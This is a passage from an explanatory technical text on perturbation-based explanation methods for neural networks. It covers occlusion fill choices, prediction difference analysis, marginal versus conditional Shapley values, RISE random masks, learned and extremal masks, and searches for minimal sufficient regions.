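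Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether such methods find the pixels that are informative. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image with a given method, replaced the top-ranked fraction with the average colour, and trained new networks from scratch on the altered images. If the method had found the informative pixels, accuracy should fall steeply. They retrained because a network that has never seen images altered this way may fail because of the alteration alone. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, while a retrained network still reached about 64%.

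In tests on three image datasets, raw gradients and integrated gradients did no better than a random ranking, and SmoothGrad did worse than the single maps it averages. The tests averaged maps from 15 noisy copies of each image, fewer than the 50 at which Smilkov and colleagues saw the maps settle. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One averages the squared gradients across the noisy copies, and the other, VarGrad, takes the variance of the gradients.

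This counts against the idea that the fluctuations are meaningless. A method that scores pixels by how much their slopes fluctuate would not find informative pixels if the fluctuations were unrelated to the image's content. In the example with the ripple, ordinary SmoothGrad gives about 1 and VarGrad gives about 50, nearly all of it from the ripple. So ordinary SmoothGrad may produce its clean pictures partly by averaging away useful information.

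However, the experiment has a weakness that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, which is that the retrained network is not the one that produced the maps. It can learn to use any remaining information, including information the original network ignored, so a map could be right about the original and still score badly. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) adds that the positions of the missing pixels also carry information. If a map neatly covers a dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole that a new network could learn to recognise. This would penalise clean maps in particular, but it probably doesn't fully explain SmoothGrad's poor result, since the squared version also averages over noisy copies and did well.

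## Choosing what to put in place of the hidden region

A grey square or a dog-shaped hole in a photograph can itself give a network information. A convolutional network, the type that Zeiler and Fergus used, slides small filters across a complete grid of numbers, so no part of the photograph can be left empty. An occlusion map therefore always compares the photograph with another picture, and the drop *R* depends on both.

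The grey square on the Pomeranian hides the head, but it also adds four straight edges and a flat surface that few photographs of dogs contain. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data the network learned from. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023), in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space*, point out that a drop in the network's score after ordinary occlusion may come from either this unfamiliarity or the loss of the region. In medical imaging, Innani and colleagues warn that a patch of solid colour on a microscope slide looks like nothing in real tissue and distorts the map.

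In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out scattered patches of a photograph of a flatworm, and a convolutional network labelled the result "crossword puzzle". When they blacked out other patches, the label became "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling". The network seems to have responded to the pattern of black squares rather than to the worm still visible between them.

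Putting the same square over unimportant background gives only a rough estimate of how much the square itself changes the score, because the square's edges may matter more beside a face than against the sky.

### The usual replacements

| Replacement | What the network receives | What a drop in the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or zero | A flat patch with sharp edges | Loss of the region, plus the effect of the patch |
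| Average colour | A flat patch that usually stands out less | The same, usually with a smaller jump in brightness |
| Blur | The region's colours and coarse shapes | Dependence on the region's fine detail |
| Noise | Random grain | Loss of the region, plus the effect of the grain |
| Patches from other images | Real content that may not fit the scene | How far this content moves the score from its average over typical contents |
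| A generated fill that fits the surroundings | A plausible complete picture | Dependence on whatever the surroundings do not reveal |
| Dropped token (transformers only) | A shorter list of patches, with no filling | Loss of the region, plus any effect of the shorter list |

None of the usual fillings is neutral, and Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for treating any of them as a good stand-in for absence. Black is popular because inputs near zero seem to have no effect in a simple model, but this reasoning fails if the model adds constants or only part of the image is black. Zero is also ambiguous, since it is black in the original file but a shade of grey in the input to many networks, where the software has subtracted the average colour.

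A flat colour also changes some regions more than others. A black patch over a black dog's nose changes very little, so the nose will look unimportant even if the network uses it. Blur has the same weakness, since it barely changes a clear sky. If blurring the dog's head barely lowers the score, the head could still matter a great deal, because its coarse shape survives the blur and may be enough for the network.

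### Averaging over many fillings: prediction difference analysis

Instead of choosing one replacement, we can try several and average the results. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, developed a method of this kind called prediction difference analysis, building on work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko from 2008. It asks what probability the network would give to class *c* if the contents of a patch were unknown. Let *w* stand for possible contents of the patch. Then

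*p*(*c* | *x* without the patch) = Σ_w *p*(*w* | rest of the image) × *p*(*c* | *x* with *w* in the patch).

Conditional sampling weights each possible content *w* of the hidden region by its probability given the rest of the image, *p*(*w* | rest of the image). The older method, marginal sampling, uses *p*(*w*) instead, which ignores the surroundings. The difference is large in photographs. For example, a red pixel is fairly common overall but very unlikely in the middle of a blue sky.

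Nobody can add up all possible contents of a patch, so the method estimates the sum from samples:

1. Take a patch 10 pixels wide and the 14-pixel square around it.
2. Draw contents for the patch from a probability model, given the surrounding ring of pixels.
3. Run the network on the image with these contents and record the probability of *c*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10 samples, and average the probabilities.
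5. Compare the average with the probability for the original image.
6. Do this for every position of the patch, and give each pixel the average result of the patches that covered it.

The comparison in step 5 uses odds, where odds(*p*) = *p*/(1 − *p*):

*WE* = log₂ odds(*c* | *x*) − log₂ odds(*c* | *x* without the patch).

*WE* stands for weight of evidence, and its sign has the same meaning as the sign of *R*. In a network with two classes, the natural logarithm of the odds is the gap between the logits. When the dog logit in the earlier example loses 3 and then another 3, the weight of evidence is 4.3 both times, so unlike the probability it doesn't flatten out while the network is confident. (A probability of exactly 1 would make the odds infinite, so Zintgraf and colleagues first move every probability slightly towards an equal chance for all classes. With 1.3 million training photographs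 and 1,000 classes, their formula caps the odds at about 1,300 to 1.)

The probability model for the patches was a multivariate normal distribution, which describes only the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (Zintgraf, Cohen and Welling, 2016), an earlier version of the work, estimated this distribution from about 25,000 patches. The ring around the patch is only 2 pixels wide, so the model predicts 100 hidden pixels from 96 visible ones. It can probably continue a colour or a gradual change in brightness, but it can't generate details such as a dog's eye.

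Zintgraf and colleagues compared this with marginal sampling, which used patches from the same position in other photographs. For an ostrich and a saxophone, conditional sampling gave maps more concentrated on the object. Marginal sampling gave high values to parts of the saxophone that were easy to predict from neighbouring pixels. The maps also showed evidence against the correct class. In a photograph of a cockatoo, the face supported the label "cockatoo" but parts of the body counted against it. Zintgraf and colleagues think the body supported the network's second choice, "white wolf".

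Patch size also mattered. Replacing a single pixel had a measurable effect, which surprised the researchers, but the signs in such a map were hard to interpret. Very large patches gave blurry maps, and a width of 10 pixels seemed a good compromise.

These comparisons were made by eye, so they don't show that the more concentrated maps are more accurate. The method also changes what the map measures. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that a region is now bright only if it matters to the class and its surroundings don't reveal what it contains. They expect a better generator to darken predictable regions further. If a generator could reconstruct the Pomeranian's head perfectly from its body, the head would get a value of zero, even if the network used nothing else.

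The averaging takes a lot of computation. A 10-pixel patch has 46,225 positions on a 224-pixel image, so drawing 10 samples at each position requires 462,250 runs of the network. One map took 20 minutes for AlexNet, the fastest of three image networks, and 70 minutes for VGG, the slowest.

Zintgraf and colleagues also tested their method on brain scans from 100 patients with HIV and 70 healthy people. The classifier was a logistic regression, a linear model whose output is converted to a probability, and it was right 69.3% of the time on a balanced selection of the scans. The maps were less scattered than a plot of the model's weights, which is the usual display in neuroscience. But the weights are the entire classifier here, so some of their scatter is probably real, and averaging over overlapping patches would smooth it away whether or not it was noise. Zintgraf and colleagues claim no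 medical validity for these maps.

### What black patches do to a network

Vision transformers let us remove a region without putting anything in its place. A transformer cuts an image into patches and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the patch's content and position. Its layers can combine information from any number of tokens, so we can delete the hidden patches' tokens before the first layer. However, the hidden region has to consist of whole patches.

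Jain and colleagues compared dropping tokens with blacking out patches. They tested two networks of similar size on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network with 26 million weights, and ViT-S is a transformer with 22 million. They removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels one after another, either in random order or starting with the most or the least important. For the ResNet they blacked out the patches, and for the transformer they dropped the tokens.

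ImageNet's classes are about equally common, so the predictions for a large sample should be spread across them. When half of each image was black, the ResNet's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, including "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", while the transformer's stayed evenly spread. The ResNet's predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were blacked out first, which suggests that the black patches caused the changes, rather than the missing content. By the time a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new predictions were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The transformer's new predictions were usually related to the originals, as when "flatworm" became "sea slug".

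They then measured how this affects explanations made with LIME, a method that hides many random sets of regions and fits a linear model to the scores. They made explanations with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed hardly more than random ones. The transformer's necessarily agreed perfectly, because its regions were hidden by dropping tokens, which doesn't involve a colour.

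Another test removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. For the ResNet, removing patches ranked by its own explanations changed about as many predictions as removing patches ranked by another network's explanations or at random. For the transformer, removing patches ranked by its own explanations changed the most predictions. This result is stronger evidence for dropping tokens than the agreement between colours, because the procedure does not guarantee it.

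The main comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches, so the gap is not entirely due to the tokens. Jain and colleagues cite a finding that transformers lose accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks when large regions are masked. The results also apply most directly to methods that hide much of the image at once. A 32-pixel patch hides only 2% of a 224-pixel photograph, which probably disturbs the network much less than blacking out a quarter of it.

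### Making the network used to gaps

If black patches disrupt a network's predictions because its training images contained none, we could add them to those images. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet on images with a random half of the patches blacked out. Many more patches could then be removed before its predictions changed, and explanations of those predictions now did better than random ones.

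Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, developed the same idea for text and argued more carefully for why it is needed. They argue that, for one particular trained network, there is no difference between a score falling because information was lost and a score falling because the input was strange. Replacing the features changed the output in either case, so the usual worry that we can't tell the two apart doesn't arise. The altered input could only have been familiar to a different network.

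Their own objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network has learned from its data about which features count for or against an answer, but an unfamiliar replacement makes the explanation depend on accidents of training too. Suppose we train a network to judge whether single words are positive or negative, and then explain its answers by comparing each word's score with the score for a special "mask" token. The mask never appeared in the training data, so its score depends largely on the random starting weights and the settings of the training procedure. These therefore affect the explanation as well. Similarly, two image networks could agree on every ordinary photograph and still give different occlusion maps because they react differently to grey squares.

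Hase and colleagues tested five replacements on two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measured the models' accuracy. They removed the same tokens for each replacement, so any difference in accuracy came from the replacement. The two best options were the mask token and a setting that makes the network ignore a token's position. In one test, replacing tokens with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask token did.

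A generated fill, averaged over plausible words as in prediction difference analysis, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option. This may not count against realistic filling, because accuracy is a doubtful measure of how familiar an input is. If a generator fills a gap in a film review with "dull" instead of "brilliant", the sentence is still normal but its meaning changes. The network may then classify the new sentence correctly, which counts as an error because the label belongs to the original. BERT and RoBERTa were also pretrained with the mask token, which probably gave that option an advantage.

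Hase and colleagues' remedy, counterfactual training, adds a copy of each example to its training batch. The copy has the same label but keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. Across six datasets, this lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised accuracy on texts with missing tokens by up to 22.9 points. The differences between the replacements almost disappeared.

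Counterfactual training also made the explanations look worse. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, a random search selected small sets of words meant to preserve a network's answer. A network with ordinary training was 1.5 points more confident with the selected words than with the full text, while one with counterfactual training was 15.4 points less confident. Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make it easy to push a network's confidence up or down, so good results for ordinary networks can be misleading.

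The remedy is available only to people who can retrain the network, and the resulting map explains the retrained network, not the original. For networks that are already trained, Valois and colleagues propose applying rotations, colour changes and other alterations common in training to both the intact and the covered image, then measuring how far the network's internal responses to the two sets differ. But the covered region is still set to zero, so the black patch remains. Many recent networks were trained on images with random occlusions anyway, so it is worth checking how a network was trained before worrying about a grey square.

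### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that realistic filling gives wrong answers even if the filling is perfect. They therefore disagree with the view that unfamiliar inputs are a problem better filling would solve.

Their example is a function of two inputs, *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = *x*₁, which never uses *x*₂. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and in the data the two are always the same. Suppose both are 1, so the score is 1. If we hide *x*₁ and draw a replacement ignoring *x*₂, it will be 0 half the time, and the average score falls to ½. If we allow only realistic inputs, the replacement has to match *x*₂, so it is always 1 and the score doesn't change.

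Many researchers hide features in combination and calculate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the expected score when we reveal that feature, averaged over every order in which we could reveal them all. For this example, the methods give:

| Method | Credit to *x*₁ (used) | Credit to *x*₂ (unused) |
|---|---|---|
| Hide one input, marginal filling | ½ | 0 |
| Hide one input, conditional filling | 0 | 0 |
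| Shapley value, marginal filling | ½ | 0 |
| Shapley value, conditional filling | ¼ | ¼ |

With conditional filling, the Shapley value gives half the credit to *x*₂, which the function never reads. Revealing *x*₂ first also reveals *x*₁, so the expected score rises from ½ to 1. An unused input can get credit even when the correlation is imperfect. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) has a similar example in which the second input matches the first with probability *p*. When both inputs are 1, the unused one gets a credit of ½(*p* − ½), which is 0.2 when *p* = 0.9.

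Janzing and colleagues defend marginal filling by arguing that an explanation should show how the inputs to a computation cause its output. However the two features are related in the outside world, we can set *x*₁ to any value inside the computer and leave *x*₂ unchanged. On this view, any input is a valid test of *f*.

The other side replies that some of these tests are meaningless because marginal filling can create cases unlike any in the training data, such as a person with a 60-centimetre waist and a body mass index of 45. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) shows this with a scatter plot of two correlated features, where many of the artificial points lie far from any training data. The model's outputs at those points are extrapolations and may have nothing to do with how it treats real cases.

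Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right choice depends on the question. They trained a linear model on health data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal filling gave body mass index no credit, but conditional filling gave it some because it is correlated with the features in the model. That credit would mislead someone asking what the model computes, but it could help someone who suspects that a model discriminates through stand-ins for a feature its makers left out.

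Two further experiments support this division. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would fail to repay a loan, and each applicant could set their highest-ranked features to the average. Using the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much more than using the conditional one. This is almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal value of a feature is exactly the change from setting it to the average. In the second, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, because it also gave credit to genes the model had left out. When they used a model that spreads its weights across correlated genes, marginal filling could spread the credit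 too. So changing the model instead of the filling can sometimes answer a question about the data.

Marginal filling shows what the function does with this input, while conditional filling shows how informative a feature is about the output, given how features go together in the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a third approach, which measures what would happen to the output if the feature changed in the world and other features changed as a result. This requires knowing which features cause which, and it is hard to say what it would mean for one pixel of a photograph to cause another. Sarpong and Commey note that the marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels are not.

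Counterfactual training doesn't avoid the dispute. If we retrained the two-input function with *x*₁ hidden in some examples, it could reduce its error on those examples by using *x*₂. The retrained function would then depend on both inputs, so crediting *x*₂ would be correct for it but not for the original function.

For occlusion maps, the choice between conditional and marginal filling matters most when we want to detect a network's reliance on the background. Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" only because of the lawn. If we hide the whole lawn and a good generator fills the gap based on the visible dog (conditional filling), it often produces grass again, so the score hardly falls. Hiding the dog doesn't change the score either, so the map is almost blank even though the score depends entirely on the grass. If we fill the gap with patches from other photographs instead (marginal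 filling), roads, carpets and water replace the lawn, and the score falls. Comparing the two maps is more informative than choosing between them. A region that is bright with marginal filling and dark with conditional filling may be one that the network uses and that can be predicted from its surroundings. The score may also have fallen only because the pasted patches looked strange, and a second kind of crude filling, such as blur, can help distinguish these explanations.

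## Hiding regions in combination and searching for the decisive ones

An ordinary occlusion map is made by hiding one region at a time, so it can miss the effect of hiding two regions together, whatever we replace them with. For example, a network might answer "dog" for a photograph of two dogs if at least one of them is visible. If *a* and *b* stand for the dogs, each 1 when visible and 0 when hidden, the score is *f* = max(*a*, *b*). Another network might answer "bicycle" for a photograph of a bicycle only if both wheels are visible. If *a* and *b* now stand for the wheels, the score is *f* = *ab*.

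| Visible | Two dogs, either is enough | Two wheels, both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| *a* and *b* | 1 | 1 |
| Only *a* | 1 | 0 |
| Only *b* | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Hiding one dog doesn't lower the score, because the other is still visible. Both dogs therefore get a zero and the map is blank, although hiding the pair would lower the score from 1 to 0. This redundancy is the main reason not to read a dark region as unimportant. The wheels have the opposite problem, as in the earlier example of *x*₁*x*₂. Hiding either wheel lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each gets a 1 and the two drops add up to 2, although the score can fall by only 1.

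### Shapley values and interactions

Shapley values correct the totals by averaging each region's effect over all orders of removal. Hiding the first dog leaves the score unchanged, and hiding the second lowers it by 1. Each dog comes second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of ½. With the wheels, hiding the first lowers the score by 1 and hiding the second lowers it no further, so each wheel also has a value of ½. The values now add up to 1 in both photographs, as they should, but they are identical, so they don't show whether the network needs one of the regions or both.

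Sarpong and Commey trace the method to Lloyd Shapley's 1953 work on games with many players, in which a set of visible regions corresponds to a coalition. For *n* regions, the value of region *i* is

*φ*_i = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × (*f*(*S* with *i*) − *f*(*S*)).

Here *S* runs over every set of the other regions, |*S*| is the number of regions in it, and *f*(*S*) is the score when only those regions are visible. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the regions in *S* appear before *i*. Computing the average exactly requires the score for every possible set of regions. A photograph cut into a 7-by-7 grid has 2⁴⁹ such sets, about 563 trillion, so in practice people estimate the average from a sample of orders.

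A different combination of the same four scores recovers what the Shapley values lose:

*I* = *f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) + *f*(none).

This interaction term is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the dogs and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for the wheels. A negative value means the regions can substitute for each other, and a positive one means they work only together. The term is zero if the effects of the two regions simply add up.

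We could calculate *I* for every pair of regions in the grid while leaving the rest of the photograph visible. That takes one run for the full image, 49 with one region hidden and 1,176 with two hidden, which is fewer runs than a fine-grained occlusion map needs. But if the photograph has three dogs, every pair has an interaction of zero, because the third dog is always in view. We would have to hide regions in threes, which can be done in 18,424 ways. With more duplicates, there are soon too many combinations to test, so researchers either sample them at random or search for the few that matter.

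"Iterative mapping" is one name for this kind of work, but it has no settled definition. Here it means building a map by repeatedly changing the input and rerunning the network, whether the masks are random or each one improves on the last.

### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced a method that hides about half of the image at once, in thousands of random patterns. RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, and for a 224-pixel image it goes as follows:

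1. Fill a 7-by-7 grid with ones and zeros, each with probability ½.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by smooth interpolation, which gives the mask soft edges.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position, so that the cells don't always fall in the same places.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the network and record the probability of the class.
5. Repeat for *N* masks and give each pixel *j* the value

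*S*_j = (1/*pN*) Σ_k *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*_k) *m*_kj.

In this formula, *m*_kj is the value of mask *k* at pixel *j*, ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and *p* is ½. The result estimates the average score over all the masks that leave pixel *j* visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) derives this reading by ignoring the interpolation, which makes some mask values fractional. The grid is coarse because switching single pixels on and off could produce the kind of grainy pattern that makes a network's score jump, and because covering so many possible masks would take far more samples.

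In the photograph of two dogs, the score is always 1 when a given dog is visible. For a patch of lawn, the average is ¾, because three of the four combinations leave at least one dog in view. RISE therefore highlights the dogs, which one-at-a-time occlusion missed completely. In the bicycle photograph, each wheel gets ½ and the background gets ¼. An irrelevant pixel gets the average score rather than zero, so only the contrast within a map is meaningful. That contrast is ¼ in both photographs, so RISE, like the Shapley value, does not show whether one of the two objects is enough or both are needed. The contrast also shrinks as duplicates are added. With five dogs, each dog gets 1 and the lawn gets 31/32.

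In one of Petsiuk and colleagues' examples, a ResNet-50 network identified a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" was bright on the one black sheep, while the map for "sheep" was bright on the white ones. They suggest that the training data contained few black sheep, but confirming this would require checking the data. Because the method uses only the network's output, they could also apply it to a captioning system, using the probability of a word such as "carriage" as the score.

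A broader test removes pixels in the order of each map, most important first, and tracks the class probability. On ResNet-50, the area under the probability curve was 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for an ordinary sliding window, where lower is better. A second test instead restores pixels to a blurred image, and there the area was 0.727 for RISE and 0.662 for the sliding window, where higher is better. LIME came between the two on both measures. However, the RISE maps used 8,000 masks, and a 64-pixel window with a stride of 8 has only 441 positions, so some of RISE's advantage may come from the larger number of network runs or from a poor choice of window.

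Random sampling also leaves noise in the map. Petsiuk and colleagues show cases where RISE found the important features but left the background speckled, especially with objects of different sizes. Halving this noise takes four times as many masks. A more basic worry is that a half-hidden photograph is a strange input, like those that misled the ResNet in Jain and colleagues' tests. The soft edges of RISE masks may reduce this effect, but the scores still describe how the network responds to pictures with half their content missing.

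### Learning a mask

Instead of averaging over thousands of masks, we can look for a single mask that is as small as possible and still destroys the score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, find it by gradient descent, the procedure that also trains networks. Here the network's weights stay fixed and the mask changes. A mask value *m*(*u*) of 1 keeps pixel *u* as it is, and a value of 0 blurs it heavily. The search minimises

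*λ*₁ Σ_u (1 − *m*(*u*)) + *λ*₂ Σ_u |∇*m*(*u*)|^*β* + average of *f*(shifted image under the mask).

The last term is the class probability, which the search tries to lower. The first term is a penalty on the hidden area, without which the best mask would simply blur everything. The second adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values and so penalises ragged shapes. Fong and Vedaldi set *λ*₁ to 0.0001, *λ*₂ to 0.01 and *β* to 3. One round has three steps:

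1. Enlarge a 28-by-28 mask to the size of the image, smooth it, shift the image by a few random pixels and apply the blur.
2. Run the network and use backpropagation to find how the objective would change with each mask value.
3. Move every mask value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective.

The mask produced after 300 rounds is the explanation. Fong and Vedaldi call this task the deletion game. In the matching preservation game, the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is blurred.

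In the toy photographs, the deletion mask hides both dogs as long as the area penalty is small, because hiding only one has no effect. For the bicycle, it hides a single wheel. The preservation mask keeps one dog but both wheels. Together, the two masks show that the network needs only one of the dogs but both of the wheels. One mask on its own could mislead. For example, the deletion mask for the bicycle makes the wheel it leaves visible look unimportant, and the objective does not determine which wheel that is.

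This distinction is easy to overlook in practice. Fong and Vedaldi call the parts that their masks pick out, such as the face of a Pekinese and the upper half of a truck, "minimally sufficient". But those masks come from the deletion game, so hiding the parts is enough to destroy the network's answer. The preservation game would test whether the parts alone are enough to produce it.

Some of the results can be checked by hand, which is a strength of the method. For the truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the "truck" probability from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered it sharply. In a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some training images for this class,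 which seemed to show more spoons than jars.

Fong and Vedaldi also drew the tightest box around each method's bright region and measured how large it had to be to remove 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% of the score. Their boxes were the smallest on average at every level, but the search optimises something close to this measure, so the result mostly confirms that the search works. On a test of whether the brightest point falls on the object, the learned masks did worse than plain occlusion, scoring 37.5% against 44.5% on about 20,000 images from the COCO collection. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well on this test, since the smallest decisive part of a scene need not be on the labelled object. They also noticed that the area and smoothness penalties gave poor maps for very small objects.

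### How the search goes wrong

A search that can change thousands of mask values may find an adversarial pattern that lowers the network's score without removing the object. Such a pattern can satisfy the objective, which favors a low score and a small hidden area. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask drew fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp-edged marks to the sky but didn't cover the pole it should have hidden. Both masks made the network fail, but they don't show what it normally relies on.

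The coarse grid, the smoothness penalty and the random shifts are meant to prevent this, because a trick that depends on exact pixels should fail under them. Blur also leaves less room for tricks than flat colour or noise, which can create strong contrasts. To test these safeguards, Fong and Vedaldi simplified the learned masks into plain blobs and applied them to 5,000 images with three fillings (blur, a constant colour and noise). The scores fell quickly with all three, even though the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that most of the masks cover regions that matter, but the result is an average, so it doesn't show that any particular mask does.

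The result can also depend on where the search starts. Suppose the network adds up the evidence from the two dogs and caps the sum at 1, so that *f* = min(*a* + *b*, 1). This function gives the same four scores as max(*a*, *b*). When both dogs are fully visible, the score is saturated and its slope is zero. The area penalty favours hiding nothing, so a search that starts from the untouched photograph never moves. A search that starts with both dogs hidden stays there, which is the better answer. Fong and Vedaldi start from a disc in the centre of the image, just large enough to produce 99% of the drop in score from blurring the whole picture. This keeps the search from getting stuck at the untouched photograph, but it probably helps most with objects in the middle of the frame.

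Two years later, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) conceded in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* that the balance between the penalties had no clear meaning. A probability, an area and a measure of raggedness are in different units. Changing *λ*₁ or *λ*₂ changes the mask, and there is no principled way to choose their values.

### Fixing the area in advance

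They solve this by fixing the region's area, for example at exactly 10% of the image, and searching for the one that keeps the score highest when the rest is blurred. They repeat the search for six areas from 5% to 80% and take the smallest region that matches the score of the untouched image. This region is an extremal perturbation.

To hold the area constant, the method sorts the mask values from low to high and compares them with a perfect mask of the same area. For example, in an image of four pixels with a target area of 50%, the mask (0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.8) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9), the target is (0, 0, 1, 1), and the sum of the squared differences is 0.10. The search multiplies this sum by a very large weight, so the mask ends up almost entirely black and white with the right proportion of each. Once the weight is large enough, its exact value hardly matters. The method also builds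 the mask from soft discs, which keep it smooth, so a penalty on raggedness is no longer necessary.

Because we can now set the area, we can measure how the score changes as the area grows. For a photograph of a porcupine, the best 15% of the image scored higher than the complete photograph. Hiding the best 20% lowered the score about as far as blurring everything did. Fong and colleagues also checked whether larger areas always gave higher scores, up to the smallest area that matched the full image, and this held for 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images. They conclude that the network usually adds up evidence steadily. The percentage may overstate the support for that conclusion, since an image that needs only 10% has just one smaller area in their grid, 5%, and so passes without any comparison.

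They compared several methods on two photo collections and two networks, measuring how often the brightest point fell on the right object. Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from a late layer's responses and their gradients. Contrastive excitation backprop, another method that works backwards through the network, is not in the table but did best on ResNet-50, with 90.7% on VOC and 58.5% on COCO.

| Where the method points | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
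|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient map | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| RISE | 86.9% | 86.4% | 50.8% | 54.7% |
| Extremal perturbation | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |

On the easier collection, always pointing at the centre is right 69.6% of the time because photographers tend to centre their subjects, and the gaps between the better methods are small by comparison. The extremal masks beat RISE by 0.7 to 2.5 points. These masks are black and white and have no brightest point, so Fong and colleagues added up masks of four different areas and blurred the sum before the comparison. The result therefore partly reflects that extra step.

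If a mask is exactly extremal, no smaller smooth mask keeps the score as high, but gradient descent can't guarantee finding such a mask. Even when it does, the search returns only one mask, though others may be equally good. For the photograph with two dogs of equal size, the best small mask keeps one dog, and the search doesn't show the equally good mask that keeps the other.

### Sampling around the last map

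Vasu and Long (2020), in *Iterative and Adaptive Sampling with Spatial Attention for Black-Box Model Explanations*, combine random-mask scoring with repeated improvement. Their procedure needs no gradients from the network under study:

1. Make a first set of masks with a sliding window, 45 pixels wide with a stride of 8, and compute a map with the same formula as RISE.
2. Adjust the map with an attention map, which spreads brightness between pixels that have similar features.
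3. Keep the pixels above a threshold of 0.3.
4. Make new masks within that area, with a smaller window and stride, and compute the next map.
5. Stop when the map no longer changes, or when time runs out.

One round took about 0.8 seconds on a ResNet-50, and a user can stop early to save time. On the measures that score whole images, the maps peaked at round 15 and then got worse, which Vasu and Long attributed to oversampling. Some maps also had stripes because the window and stride did not match.

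On COCO, the method essentially tied with RISE when Vasu and Long removed or restored pixels in the order of the map. It scored 42% against RISE's 25% at pointing to the object, and its bright regions overlapped better with annotators' outlines of the objects. This gain is hard to interpret, partly because Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 51% to 56% for RISE on the same collection, so the set-up must have differed a good deal. More importantly, the attention map comes from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which already groups pixels into objects. Pulling a map towards object outlines will improve its score on a test of object outlines, whether or not the network under study depends on the entire object. The method showed no such gain on the removal test, which does not use the outlines.

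Early mistakes also persist in any adaptive search. If the first round misses one of two redundant regions, later rounds will take few samples there, and the final map will look sharper without being more complete.

### Several regions that are each enough

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, searched ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to find out how often a photograph contains several separate regions that would each be enough for a network to classify it. They cut each image into 49 patches and defined a minimal sufficient explanation as a set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence when everything else is hidden, and that contains no smaller set that does the same.

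Trying all the sets was impossible, so they used beam search, which follows several candidates at once:

1. Take the 15 patches that rank highest in an existing heatmap as the first candidates.
2. Extend each candidate by one patch, trying the 15 highest-ranked patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Run the network on all the extended sets and keep the 15 with the highest confidence.
4. Repeat until the sets reach the 90% threshold.

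For about 80% of the images, the VGG network needed no more than 10 patches, a fifth of the picture. The 10 highest-ranked patches in a single heatmap were enough for only about half of the images. A good heatmap can thus be a poor guide to which patches are enough, because its brightest patches may contain the same evidence twice.

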